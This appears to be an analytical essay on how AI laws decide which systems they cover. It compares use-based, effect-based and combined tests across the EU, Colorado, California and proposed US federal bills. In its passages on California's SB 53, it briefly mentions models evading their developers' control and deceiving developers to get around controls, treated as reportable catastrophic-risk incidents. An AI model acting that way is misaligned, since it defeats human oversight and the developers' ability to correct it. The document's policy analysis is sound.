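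| Role of the list | Necessary, subject to exemptions | Necessary, along with a significant potential impact | Creates a presumption |
| Can an unlisted use qualify? | Only after the list changes | Only after the list changes | Yes, under the general definition |

The American design avoids the problem of intended purpose, because the agency classifies its own use of the system instead of what a seller says the product is for. That is easier for a government managing its own offices than for one regulating thousands of companies. The phrase "principal basis" is also fairly narrow. In the EU, a ranking tool counts if it appreciably influences who gets a job, but an American agency could argue that a score was only one of five factors and so not a principal basis for its decision.

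### Uses that nobody has listed

Companies can easily see what a list covers, but a list misses every use that its drafters overlooked or chose to leave out. For example, Colorado's law covers decisions about housing, but Annex III does not mention private tenancies. The only private services it lists are credit, life insurance and health insurance. Software that ranks applicants for a privately rented flat would be high-risk if it assessed their creditworthiness, but probably not if it predicted which of them would complain about noise.

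Another likely gap is a companion chatbot that infers from a teenager's messages that the teenager is lonely and uses this to prolong the conversation. Annex III covers emotion recognition, but only from biometric data. The European Commission counts typing rhythm as biometric data, but not the content of the text. The chatbot could therefore fall outside the high-risk class because it relies on the words, even though they may reveal more than the typing rhythm. The Act's separate ban on harmful manipulation might still apply in an extreme case.

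The Commission can add uses to Annex III without a new Act, and it must review the list every year. But it can add a use only if it falls within the eight existing areas and poses at least as much risk as the uses already listed. The European Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, which they can extend by another three. The Commission could probably add tenant-ranking software under essential services. The companion chatbot does not obviously fit any of the eight areas, so covering it might require new legislation. South Korea's government, by contrast, can add a new area by presidential decree.

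Lawmakers have already had to amend the Act's list of banned practices in this way. When the bans took effect in February 2025, the list did not include "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of real people into fake nude images, even though one called DeepNude had caused a scandal in 2019. The European Parliament and Council added a ban in July 2026, and it took effect on 2 December.

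The new ban covers systems whose declared purpose is to make such images. It also covers systems whose design or capabilities make such images a foreseeable and reproducible result, if the provider has not installed reasonable safeguards. A provider therefore can't avoid the ban just by calling its product a photo editor.

Narayanan and Kapoor had used the same kind of image as an example of information a model lacks, since a photograph does not show whether the person in it has consented. The legislators accept this, and expect a provider whose product is meant to make intimate images of real people to build in a reliable way of collecting proof of consent. But they also hold the provider of a general image generator responsible for what the generator can foreseeably produce, even if the provider never intended that use.

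## The case for judging by the effect on people

Supporters of an effect test argue that safety duties exist to protect people, so they should apply wherever a system significantly affects someone, however it works and whatever its maker calls it. The test could cover software that ranks applicants for a privately rented flat, because the ranking can keep someone from getting a home. The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't mention private tenancies.

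The test also imposes no duties on harmless uses. If a company uses the same scoring method to recommend films and rank loan applicants, only the loan ranking brings duties. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes Colorado's latest AI law as moving the focus from the technology to "real-world outcomes".

Laws that apply an effect test to individual decisions have to answer three questions:

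1. Is the decision important enough?
2. How much did the system contribute to it?
3. Did a person really decide?

### Which decisions are important enough

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has used an effect test since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or "similarly significantly affects" them. Cancelling someone's housing benefit, for example, has a legal effect. The preamble's examples of similarly significant decisions are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human involvement.

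A company may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person give their side, contest the decision and have a human step in.

The GDPR's open wording can cover decisions that nobody thought to list, whereas the American laws name the areas they cover. Colorado lists seven: education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care and essential government services. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) reports that California's privacy rules on automated decisions cover all of these except insurance and essential government services. These laws therefore begin with something close to a use test and share its main weakness. They too would miss the companion chatbot that exploits a teenager's loneliness, because it makes no decision in any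 of the listed areas.

The laws also differ on how bad the result must be. As Zweifel-Keegan explains, California covers only the "provision or denial" of a service, while Colorado also covers worse prices or terms that are likely to limit a person's access. Suppose a landlord's software sets one applicant's deposit at two months' rent instead of the usual one month's. At a rent of $1,800, the applicant needs another $1,800 to move in and may not be able to afford the flat, even though the landlord hasn't denied it to them.

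### How much the system contributed

Article 22 looks easy to avoid because it covers only decisions based *solely* on automated processing. A bank could buy a credit score from an agency and have an employee sign the refusal. The agency would say it had refused nobody, and the bank would say a person had made the decision.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that estimates how likely people are to repay. After a lender refused a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method in outline but kept the factors and their weights secret. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders refused almost every consumer loan application with too low a score.

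The Court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, applicants would have no protection, because they could not invoke Article 22 against the agency and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated.

The ruling closes the loophole but makes the agency's duties depend on how its customers use the score, which the agency might not know. The same score may be a decision at a bank that refuses everyone below 60, but only information at a bank that treats it as one of ten factors.

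American rules differ in how much a system must contribute to a decision before they apply. California's rules apply only if the technology substantially replaces human decision-making, whereas New York City's hiring law also covers tools that substantially assist it. Colorado's law requires only that the system "materially influence" the decision. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, objects that this threshold is much lower than California's.

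In an example from Colorado's draft rules, an employer gives an automated score the same weight as its interviewers' scores. Suppose the pass mark is 60.

| | Automated score | Interviewers' score | Average | Result | Result without the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40 | 70 | 55 | Rejected | Accepted |
| Ben | 40 | 50 | 45 | Rejected | Rejected |

California's rules would probably cover neither rejection, because the interviewers played a real part in both. Colorado's law clearly covers Ana's. Ben's is less clear, because the tool supplied half of the score but did not change the result. The law requires an output to affect the outcome, but it lists "scoring" as one way of doing so, which suggests that Ben's rejection is covered too.

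### Whether a person really decided

Human review doesn't protect people if the reviewer approves whatever the software recommends. Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities on Article 22 of the GDPR therefore require meaningful oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 puts this idea into law. A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, and anyone judging the involvement must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful. The Act also relaxes the old rule by letting companies make most significant decisions automatically if they inform people and let them respond, reach a human and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

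California requires a human reviewer to know how to interpret the output, to analyse it together with any other relevant information, and to have the authority to change the decision. An officer who handles 300 cases in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has 90 seconds for each. Even with full authority and good training, that officer could hardly analyse anything beyond the score.

The Colorado Department of Law's *Colorado Privacy Act Rules* recognise three grades of human involvement: solely automated, human reviewed and human involved. According to *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, a company must let a person opt out of profiling in the first two grades. It may refuse in the third if it provides certain information about the decision.

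Under these laws, human involvement reduces or removes a company's duties. This gives the company a reason to add a reviewer, and a nominal reviewer costs less than a careful one. Colorado's new AI law also lets a rejected person request human review as a remedy.

### Colorado's first law and its repeal

In 2024 Colorado became the first US state to pass a comprehensive AI law. It covered "high-risk" systems, which made consequential decisions or were a "substantial factor" in making them. Developers and deployers had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful unequal treatment resulting from the use of AI. Deployers also had to run risk-management programmes and assess their systems' impact.

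To be a "substantial factor", a system only had to assist with a decision and be capable of altering it, according to Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework*. An applicant's score could therefore count even if the recruiter had ignored it.

Governor Jared Polis signed the law but complained about its "complex compliance regime" and wanted it amended. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law, and the US Justice Department moved to join the case. According to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), the suit relied on the constitutional rights to free speech and equal protection.

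SB 26-189 replaced the 2024 law, which never took effect. FastDemocracy's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records the bill's introduction on 1 May and the governor's signature on 14 May.

SB 26-189 applies to consequential decisions made from 1 January 2027. To "materially influence" a decision, a system's output must be more than a trivial factor ("non-de minimis" in the law's words) and must affect the outcome. It is no longer enough that the system could have changed the outcome, so the new test fits the argument for judging by effect better.

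The duties are much lighter than before. Developers must give deployers documentation on intended uses, training data and known limitations. Deployers must keep records for three years, in addition to giving the notice before use and the explanation after an adverse decision. A rejected person can ask to correct wrong facts and to have a human reconsider the decision "to the extent commercially reasonable". If the software recorded that an applicant had worked somewhere for two years instead of five, the applicant could correct that, but not the score itself.

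The August version of the state's rules, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), shows what an explanation might contain. A landlord who charged a larger deposit because of a risk score would have to disclose the score, such as 82 out of 100, and the data behind it, rather than just cite "internal standards".

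Many of the law's exemptions do not depend on how badly a decision affects someone. Health care is one of the seven areas, but most hospitals and health insurers have only a few disclosure duties unless they are making employment decisions. Insurers that already follow Colorado's rules on algorithms in insurance count as complying. The law also excludes fraud prevention, although a mistaken fraud alert can freeze a person's bank account. A patient who loses treatment because of a faulty prediction is as badly affected as an applicant who loses a job, though there may be good reasons to avoid overlapping rules.

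EPIC, a privacy group, criticised the repeal for removing the duty of care and the impact assessments. It also objected that only the attorney general can enforce the new law, so people cannot sue under it. Until 2030, the attorney general must generally give a company sixty days to fix a violation, unless the violation cannot be fixed or was knowing or repeated. The Colorado General Assembly budgeted $46,190 for the law's first year, assuming the work would take 40% of one employee's time.

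Enforcement may not begin on 1 January. In the xAI case, the court ordered the attorney general not to pursue violations of the old law or its replacement that occur before the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction, or within 14 days after the ruling. Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that the suspension was still in place in early October.

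### The meaning of "materially influence"

The attorney general's office had to decide how small a factor could be and still count. In August, the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two standards. Standard 1 would exclude a factor only if its impact was "trifling, trivial, or incidental". Standard 2 would exclude any factor that was not a "substantial factor", and a factor could fail that test if other information played a significantly larger role.

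A factor with little weight on average can still determine the result for people near the pass mark. Suppose an employer scores applicants out of 100, with up to 85 points from interviews and 15 from software. Fifteen points are not trivial, so Standard 1 would cover the software. Under Standard 2, the employer could argue that the interviews mattered far more. But if the pass mark is 60, an applicant who gets 52 points from the interviews and 3 from the software fails because of the software score, since 8 points from the software would have been enough to pass.

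Both standards included a presumption to help with proof. The state would presume that an output, such as a rank or score, had materially influenced a decision if it met three conditions:

- It concerned the person in question.
- The decision-maker reviewed it, or someone used it to screen what the decision-maker saw.
- It was consistent with the outcome.

The employer could then produce evidence to the contrary. According to the law blog Byte Back (2026), Standard 2 would make it easier to argue that a tool falls outside the law.

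The US Chamber of Commerce's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) welcomed the state's choice of Standard 2 in its October draft but argued that the presumption treated correlation as causation. Agreement is weak evidence of influence, because a careful reviewer and an accurate tool will often agree even if neither influences the other. If each makes the right yes-or-no decision 90 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, they will agree in 82 per cent of cases (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

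The presumption may still be a good rule, because it puts the burden of proof on the party that has the evidence. The employer can keep a record of what the recruiter read and in what order, which a rejected applicant can't see. The rule does create extra paperwork for employers whose reviewers already judge applicants independently.

AFSA (2026), a trade association for consumer lenders, had a narrower concern and asked the state to treat consistently applied cut-offs, such as a minimum credit score, as evidence against material influence. The October draft did so. Crenshaw wanted to go further and entirely exclude tools that apply fixed "if-then" rules. That would bring back a technique test, even though an applicant who misses a cut-off by one point does not get the loan however the tool works.

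Consumer groups thought the drafts were too weak. EPIC said at the October hearing that many of the rules would let deployers keep avoiding responsibility for harm.

*Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) reports that the attorney general adopted the final rules on 19 November. According to Staney, the state now presumes that a score mattered once the recruiter has seen it. The employer can rebut this by showing that the recruiter consulted other information, had enough time and was free to overrule the tool. If the score no longer has to agree with the outcome for the presumption to apply, the state has responded to the complaint about correlation by broadening the presumption.

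### A tool that ranks 200 applicants

Suppose 200 people apply for one job. A tool ranks them and shows a recruiter the top 20. The recruiter reads those 20 applications, interviews five people and hires one. Of the 199 people who don't get the job, 180 are turned down without anyone reading their applications, and the other 19 are turned down after the recruiter has considered them.

Hiring is important enough under all four laws, so the result depends on the tool's contribution and the recruiter's part.

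| | The 180 nobody read | The 19 the recruiter read |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Probably covered, as a solely automated rejection | Probably not covered, unless the recruiter mostly followed the ranking |
| UK | Probably covered, but permitted with safeguards | Not covered if the recruiter's involvement was meaningful |
| California | Probably covered if the employer is large enough | Not covered if the recruiter met the three conditions |
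| Colorado | Presumed covered, and hard to rebut | Possibly presumed covered, but easier to rebut |

Under the GDPR, the employer could argue that automated sifting was necessary to enter into a contract with someone. In their guidelines, the data protection authorities accept that this may be true for an employer with tens of thousands of applications. The argument is much less convincing for 200 applications, which a recruiter could read in ten hours at three minutes each.

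California's rules apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of about $28 million, while Colorado's law has no size limit. Even a large Californian employer may not have to offer an opt-out if it uses a tool solely to assess how well people could do the job, and the tool works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate.

*Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, a note by the law firm Fisher Phillips, concluded from Colorado's August draft that the presumption would apply if a recruiter looked at a ranked list and hired from the top of it. For the 180, the employer can hardly show that a person independently weighed other information, because nobody looked at any. For the 19, it can point to the recruiter's notes. If the employer kept no notes, it might have to send 199 explanations within thirty days.

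The ranking affects the 180 applicants most, and all four laws probably cover them, which supports the effect test. But that result depends on a small design detail. If the tool listed all 200 applicants in order and the recruiter stopped reading after the twentieth, the same people would lose their chance, yet the employer could say that a person had access to every application and chose where to stop.

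### Severe harm as a trigger

An effect test can also depend on physical harm or financial loss instead of a decision about one person. California's SB 53, which applies to the developers of frontier models, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to either of two results in a single incident:

- death or serious injury to more than 50 people
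- more than $1 billion in damage to property, or loss of it

The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded its developer's or user's control, or acted without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or in conduct that would be a serious crime if a person did it, such as murder or theft.

This definition identifies the dangers for large developers to assess before any harm occurs. It also helps determine which events developers must report afterwards to the state's Office of Emergency Services. A developer generally has 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it, but only 24 hours to alert an authority if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

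California's legislature also required reports of some incidents that fall short of the catastrophic threshold. Developers must report even a single injury if it results from a loss of control over the model or from the theft of its parameters. They must also report one kind of event in which nobody has been hurt. This is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Because this last trigger depends on the model's behaviour, officials can learn of the risk before it causes any deaths.

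Liability is the oldest test based on effect. Courts can award damages for careless conduct without a list of uses or a compute threshold. A revised EU directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for injuries caused by defects, even if they were not careless. Colorado's SB 26-189 leaves the state's existing discrimination law in place and has courts divide fault between developers and deployers.

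Liability has no fixed boundary, so it can cover harms that no legislator foresaw. It also gives companies a reason to take precautions without officials having to specify them. But the incentive is weak when the possible harm exceeds what the company could pay. Suppose a laboratory with $50 million in assets runs a 1 per cent risk of causing $1 billion in damage. The expected harm is $10 million, but the laboratory can lose only its assets, so its own expected loss is $500,000. It has no financial reason to spend $2 million on a precaution that would remove the risk, although the precaution would be well worth the money to everyone else. Compulsory insurance can narrow this gap, but no insurer could pay the full cost of the largest disasters.

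### Late, small and uncertain effects

The most serious objection to effect tests is that people often learn of the effect too late to prevent it. A report on a catastrophe may help prevent the next one, but only after the first 51 victims have been harmed.

Supporters can reply that people often know how much is at stake before they know the result. An employer knows that hiring matters before it rejects anyone, which is why Colorado can require a notice in advance. SB 53 similarly requires developers to assess foreseeable catastrophes. The reply works well for hiring and lending, where the same kind of decision recurs thousands of times. But for a new kind of disaster, a developer has to predict the effect from what the model can do, so the effect test needs a capability test if it is to apply before the harm occurs.

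Small harms to many people are a separate problem, because each can fall below the threshold. If a pricing program overcharges two million customers by three dollars a month, the total is $72 million a year, but no single customer loses access to anything important. SB 53 adds losses together only within a single incident, so three unconnected incidents of $400 million each would not meet its threshold. A chatbot that contributed to sixty suicides over two years would not meet it either, although a Colorado law, the Chatbot Safety Act, requires chatbot operators to have procedures for users at risk of suicide.

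Discrimination can be just as hard to see in individual cases. Suppose 5,000 men and 5,000 equally qualified women apply to a large employer, and a biased tool selects 10 per cent of the men and 9 per cent of the women for interview. Fifty women have lost an interview, but none of them can tell from the explanation she receives that she is one of the fifty. Detecting the bias requires comparing the groups, which the impact assessments under Colorado's 2024 law could have done. The explanations under the 2026 law go to each person separately.

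The remaining objection is that nobody knows exactly what "materially" or "similarly significant" means. Colorado's drafts replaced one adjective with several others, and an employer could reasonably disagree with the state about whether 15 points out of 100 are "substantial". Presumptions and worked examples clarify the law more than synonyms do. The uncertainty also matters less when the duty is light. A Colorado landlord who isn't sure whether a tool counts can post a public notice cheaply, but an individual explanation costs more because the landlord must find out how the tool reached its score.

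## The case for combining tests

Tests of technique, capability, use and effect each miss some harms that another would catch. Supporters of combining them conclude that no single test should decide which systems fall under safety duties.

Laws can combine tests in two ways, and a single law can use both. A sequential design applies a simple test to many systems, then a more exact test to those that meet the first, with heavier duties at each stage. A parallel design gives each duty its own trigger, so one system may fall under several duties for unrelated reasons.

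### A cheap filter, then a closer look

Heim and Koessler's plan to use training compute as a first filter is a sequential design.

Suppose again that 10 of 100 systems are dangerous. A strict cut-off on a proxy flags 20 systems, 7 of them dangerous, while a looser one flags 40, 9 of them dangerous. If experts then evaluate those 40, they might identify 8 of the 9 dangerous systems and misclassify 3 of the 31 harmless ones as dangerous.

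| | Systems restricted | Dangerous ones caught | Harmless ones restricted | Dangerous ones missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict filter alone | 20 | 7 | 13 | 3 |
| Loose filter, then evaluation | 11 | 8 | 3 | 2 |

The sequence restricts fewer systems and still catches more of the dangerous ones. It also saves money. If each evaluation costs $1 million, testing the 40 systems costs $40 million, while testing all 100 costs $100 million.

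If a filter selects only nine of ten dangerous systems for evaluation, even a perfect evaluation will miss the tenth. Testing in sequence therefore requires a wide filter, which is tolerable only if the systems it selects face nothing worse than a test. It also requires reliable evaluations.

### Separate triggers for separate duties

The argument for a parallel design is that different duties prevent different harms and apply at different times. For example, a laboratory might train a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, sell a chatbot and a CV-ranking product in the EU, and use the ranking product to hire its own staff in Colorado.

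| Duty | What triggers it | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate the model for systemic risk (EU) | More than 10²⁵ training operations, unless the laboratory rebuts the presumption | Capability, by proxy |
| Mark the chatbot's output as artificial (EU) | An AI system generates the text | Technique |
| Meet the high-risk rules for the ranking product (EU, from December 2027) | The laboratory sells it for recruitment | Use |
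| Explain a rejection (Colorado, from January 2027) | The ranking materially influenced the decision | Effect |

If the laboratory withdraws the ranking product from the EU, its high-risk duties there end, but it must still evaluate the model. A badly chosen test also affects only the duty it triggers. If 10²⁵ turns out to be the wrong threshold, rejected applicants in Colorado still get their explanations.

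### What the California Report recommended

Governor Newsom requested the California Report in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047. In the report's chapter on scope, Bommasani and colleagues distinguish four kinds of threshold by what each measures.

| What the threshold measures | Example from another field | Their judgement for AI |
|---|---|---|
| The developer, such as its number of employees | US rules on recording workplace injuries partly exempt firms with up to 10 employees | Generally undesirable in its usual forms |
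| The cost of building the model, including compute | US clean-air permits depend on whether a facility emits 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year | Compute should never be the only test |
| The model's properties, such as its test results | The limit on lead in children's products | Promising, but with practical problems |
| The model's impact, such as its number of users | The EU applies stricter rules to online platforms with 45 million monthly users | Promising, but with practical problems |

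They argue against a test of company size because small companies can build influential and risky models. They give the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example, and note that even OpenAI and Anthropic may look small by head count. A size test could also cover a huge company in another industry that is only trying out AI.

They add to the familiar objections to compute tests by arguing that models for different kinds of data, such as text and images, use vastly different amounts of compute. They accept compute at most as an initial filter.

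They think evaluations and measures of impact fit the purpose of safety law best, but neither was ready in 2025. Nobody had settled which evaluations to trust, and the developer of an open model may not know who uses it. They want governments to help build what is missing, such as independent auditing and ways of monitoring the market.

They mainly recommend starting from the law's purpose. A law meant to spare start-ups can exempt companies with few employees or little revenue. One meant to prevent misuse can select models by their results on tests of the relevant ability, and one aimed at large-scale disruption can select them by how widely they are used. This is why they accept company size as a test for some laws, despite their reservations about it.

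Practical concerns, such as whether outsiders can check the result, may then justify a different measure. Outsiders can repeat an evaluation, but they may need to monitor the developer's chips to verify training compute, and they may have no way to see how much data the developer used. The report also recommends that lawmakers be able to replace a measure as well as change its value.

Three months later, California enacted SB 53, which uses compute as a filter and imposes heavier duties based on company revenue. The light duties on smaller frontier developers suit the report's view of compute. The revenue threshold fits less well because it counts all of a company's sales, including those unrelated to AI.

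Who should be covered is still an open question. In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify*, a guide to putting SB 53 into practice. In it, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) list the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. They see the law's purpose as producing evidence, since companies hold much of the expertise and governments can check their disclosures. On that reasoning, a company matters if it can reveal something about the risks, as a small laboratory with an unusual model might. They also expect that California will have to respond to AI that fully automates AI research, a danger that can arise inside a company before it has sold anything.

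### The FRONTIER Act

The clearest sequential design in the United States is a bill in Congress. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July 2026, taking the core of a much longer draft called the Great American AI Act, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. The bill, H.R. 9925, is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It has four triggers:

1. **Training compute.** A developer that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, must publish a report on each new model it releases. It must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
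2. **A large company.** If the developer has also had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past 36 months, it must register, publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year.
3. **A very large company.** Above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending, it must also hire a government-licensed "independent verification organisation", which reports at least every six months.
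4. **A finding of danger.** The Secretary of Commerce can suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of any frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", whatever the size of its developer.

The auditor checks whether the company followed its own framework, and the verifier judges whether the framework is good enough. The bill's standard for the framework is that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a very useful model is allowed more risk than a trivial one.

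Under the bill, a company is a large developer only if it meets thresholds for both revenue and AI spending. A big retailer with one model just over the compute line would count as a large developer in California, but the bill would also require it to have spent $1 billion on AI. A well-funded laboratory with no sales would stay in the lightest tier, as in California. Once it had revenue, it would leave that tier sooner than in California, because the bill's revenue threshold is low and is checked every month.

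The Secretary's power to block a model depends on an effect test, which is whether the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines that as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Its definition of catastrophic risk, which largely follows SB 53's, already means a foreseeable chance of disaster, so a model that creates such a chance today arguably presents a "present" risk even if the disaster is years away. A developer would answer that "imminent" has to mean that harm is close. On that reading, the Secretary might have to wait until someone was about to use the model for an attack.

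The bill also deals with the excuse that a rival has already released something just as dangerous. It excludes risks from information only if people can find that information in a source other than a foundation model. Another clause covers help with weapons only if that help "is not publicly available". A developer might still rely on that clause, because it does not specify where else the help might come from.

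The Secretary could limit an emergency order to certain customers, purposes or means of access instead of stopping the whole model. For example, an order could stop unvetted customers from using a model for virology without affecting anyone else. The process can therefore lead to a restriction on use even though it begins by counting operations.

### Three ways to block a model

By December 2026 Congress had two more proposals and a revised FRONTIER Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in the newsletter *Transformer*, compares them. Trahan's revision sets no binding federal safety standards, and Obernolte has not formally joined it. Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer are still seeking advice on the text of the SAFE AI Act.

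| | When the main check applies | Who examines the model or its safeguards | What lets the government block a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | At regular intervals, for very large developers | Licensed private verifiers | A finding of imminent catastrophic risk |
| MONITOR Act | Before release of an advanced model | Independent verifiers | No finding is needed, because release requires approval |
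| SAFE AI Act, draft | Before internal use and before release | Government evaluators inside the company | A judgement that release would be unacceptably dangerous |

The proposals differ most when the evidence is unclear. Suppose tests can't establish whether a new model would help a novice make a virus. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the developer may release the model unless the Secretary finds an imminent risk, whereas under the MONITOR Act the developer has to wait for approval.

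The SAFE AI Act would require models to meet government standards. It would also give the Secretary an emergency power over models that pose a "serious and immediate danger", in the words of a release from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Hashim and colleagues report that, under the Act, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could hold companies to limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the resources that go into development, even if no model is dangerous. This power depends on a rate of change, which no test of a single model would reveal.

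The MONITOR Act would in effect write the Trump administration's current practice into law, according to Hashim and colleagues. The White House's SI Force has also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. An arrangement that rests on executive practice can cover a new kind of model within days, without waiting for Congress. It also leaves a company near the edge of the frontier with little to consult about whether its next model will be covered.

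Outside groups care about who judges the evidence as well as who is covered. In a letter to Senate leaders, a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked that the government, not AI companies, set binding standards. A sequence of tests that ends with a company's own risk thresholds would not satisfy the coalition, even if the earlier tests selected the right models.

### Overlapping duties and small firms

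Several triggers can make a company report the same event more than once. Suppose a thief copies a frontier model's parameters. The July FRONTIER Act would require a report within 72 hours even if nobody was hurt. SB 53 requires one only if the theft leads to injury or death, and generally allows 15 days. A developer would need to track two definitions, two deadlines and two recipients.

One remedy is to remove a layer of regulation. The Great American AI Act would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. None of the three current proposals overrides stronger state laws, and the coalition that wrote to the Senate opposes giving up strong state laws for weaker federal ones. A simpler remedy is a shared reporting form. Bommasani and colleagues urge governments to consolidate incident reports for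 this reason, and the two definitions here are similar enough for one report to satisfy both.

Part of the cost to small firms is finding out which duties apply. If a legal opinion on each of five triggers costs $10,000, a ten-person company would pay $50,000 to learn that it has no duties. Simple thresholds help, because a firm that has never come near 10²⁶ operations can tell for free that it falls below that threshold.

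Representative Scott Franklin, one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, argues in the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* that tying coverage to AI investment spares smaller innovators. This is true of the heavier tiers, but the lowest tier in the July text has no spending condition and still carries penalties of up to $1 million a day. A small frontier developer can afford 10²⁶ operations, so it is not a typical start-up, but it could face a penalty of up to $10 million for filing an incident report ten days late. New York penalises only large developers for such failures.

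### Gaps between the stages

A more serious problem is that a later test may never be applied to a dangerous model because an earlier test has excluded it. The July FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary block only a frontier model, so the Secretary could not block a dangerous model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, even if every expert agreed that it was dangerous. The EU avoids this problem by letting the Commission designate such models. A similar clause in the American bill would burden harmless companies very little, provided officials had to publish evidence before using it.

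The stages can also start in the wrong order. Under the SAFE AI Act, the Secretary would get emergency powers almost at once, but most other measures would begin only after 18 months. Until then the Secretary could halt a model without the evaluations meant to inform the decision. The FRONTIER Act's duty to hire a verifier begins no sooner than a year after the government licenses the first verifier able to do the work, so it never begins if no suitable organisation applies.

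Staffing also matters. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on a proposal for testing before release, points out that such a requirement can be enforced only as far as CAISI's capacity allows. It suggests that with roughly five frontier laboratories, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors from scratch. That argument would weaken if the filter covered the 81 models that Kumar and Manning expect to exceed 10²⁶ operations by the end of 2028.

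### Who updates the definition

A combined design has more parts to keep up to date, and whoever updates them decides whom the law covers. The July FRONTIER Act gives this job to an Under Secretary of Commerce, who must review the thresholds at least every two years. The official must aim for the level that best separates developers who present catastrophic risk from those who don't, taking account of better algorithms, but may only raise the thresholds, not lower them.

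The bill requires the Under Secretary to consider better algorithms, which are a reason to lower the compute threshold, but doesn't let the Under Secretary lower it. Only Congress could extend the law to a dangerous model that took less compute to train. This restriction addresses David Sacks's fear that a frontier law will spread to most of Silicon Valley, because no official could extend the law to smaller models.

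Supporters of the bill expect the verifiers to do much of the adapting. Andrew Freedman, head of the organisation Fathom, argues in a statement published by Capitol Releases that freezing perfect rules in place won't work and that competing verifiers will. Verifiers can update their tests without a new law, and the bill lets the government revoke a verifier's licence if its methods become obsolete. But verifiers examine only the companies that meet the thresholds.

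The alternative is to have a federal agency such as CAISI maintain a definition based on capability. It might publish a set of tests each year and treat any model that reached certain scores as a frontier model. This would include capable models that took little compute and exclude expensive ones that fell short of those scores. It would also give the agency great power, because officials could choose tests that brought in a company that had annoyed the government or left out one that had lobbied well.

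Legislators can limit that power. The FRONTIER Act already requires public consultation on new thresholds, published reasons and 180 days' notice, and these requirements could apply to lowering a threshold as well as raising it. They wouldn't solve the timing problem, because a developer can't know a model's scores before training it. An agency could keep a compute threshold for the duty to notify and use the capability definition only for restrictions on release, by which time the scores exist.

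## Can dangerous capability be measured before harm occurs?

A capability test can prevent harm only if it reveals a dangerous ability before anyone uses that ability. By the time a company finishes testing a model, its own staff may have been using the model for weeks, and the tests may still have missed a dangerous ability. The best evidence on whether testing can work in time comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, which have both had to decide whether models had crossed the capability thresholds in their safety frameworks.

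### Biological weapons and Anthropic's precaution

Anthropic's policy originally grouped safeguards into "AI Safety Levels". The company designed the third level, ASL-3, mainly to stop people with modest resources and expertise from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. The lower of the two biological thresholds in the current policy corresponds to ASL-3 and concerns significant help for people with only basic technical training.

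In May 2025 Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, without establishing that a model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic later explained that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But the scores alone did not show that the risk was high, because a model that answers exam questions about viruses may still be unable to guide a novice through the laboratory work.

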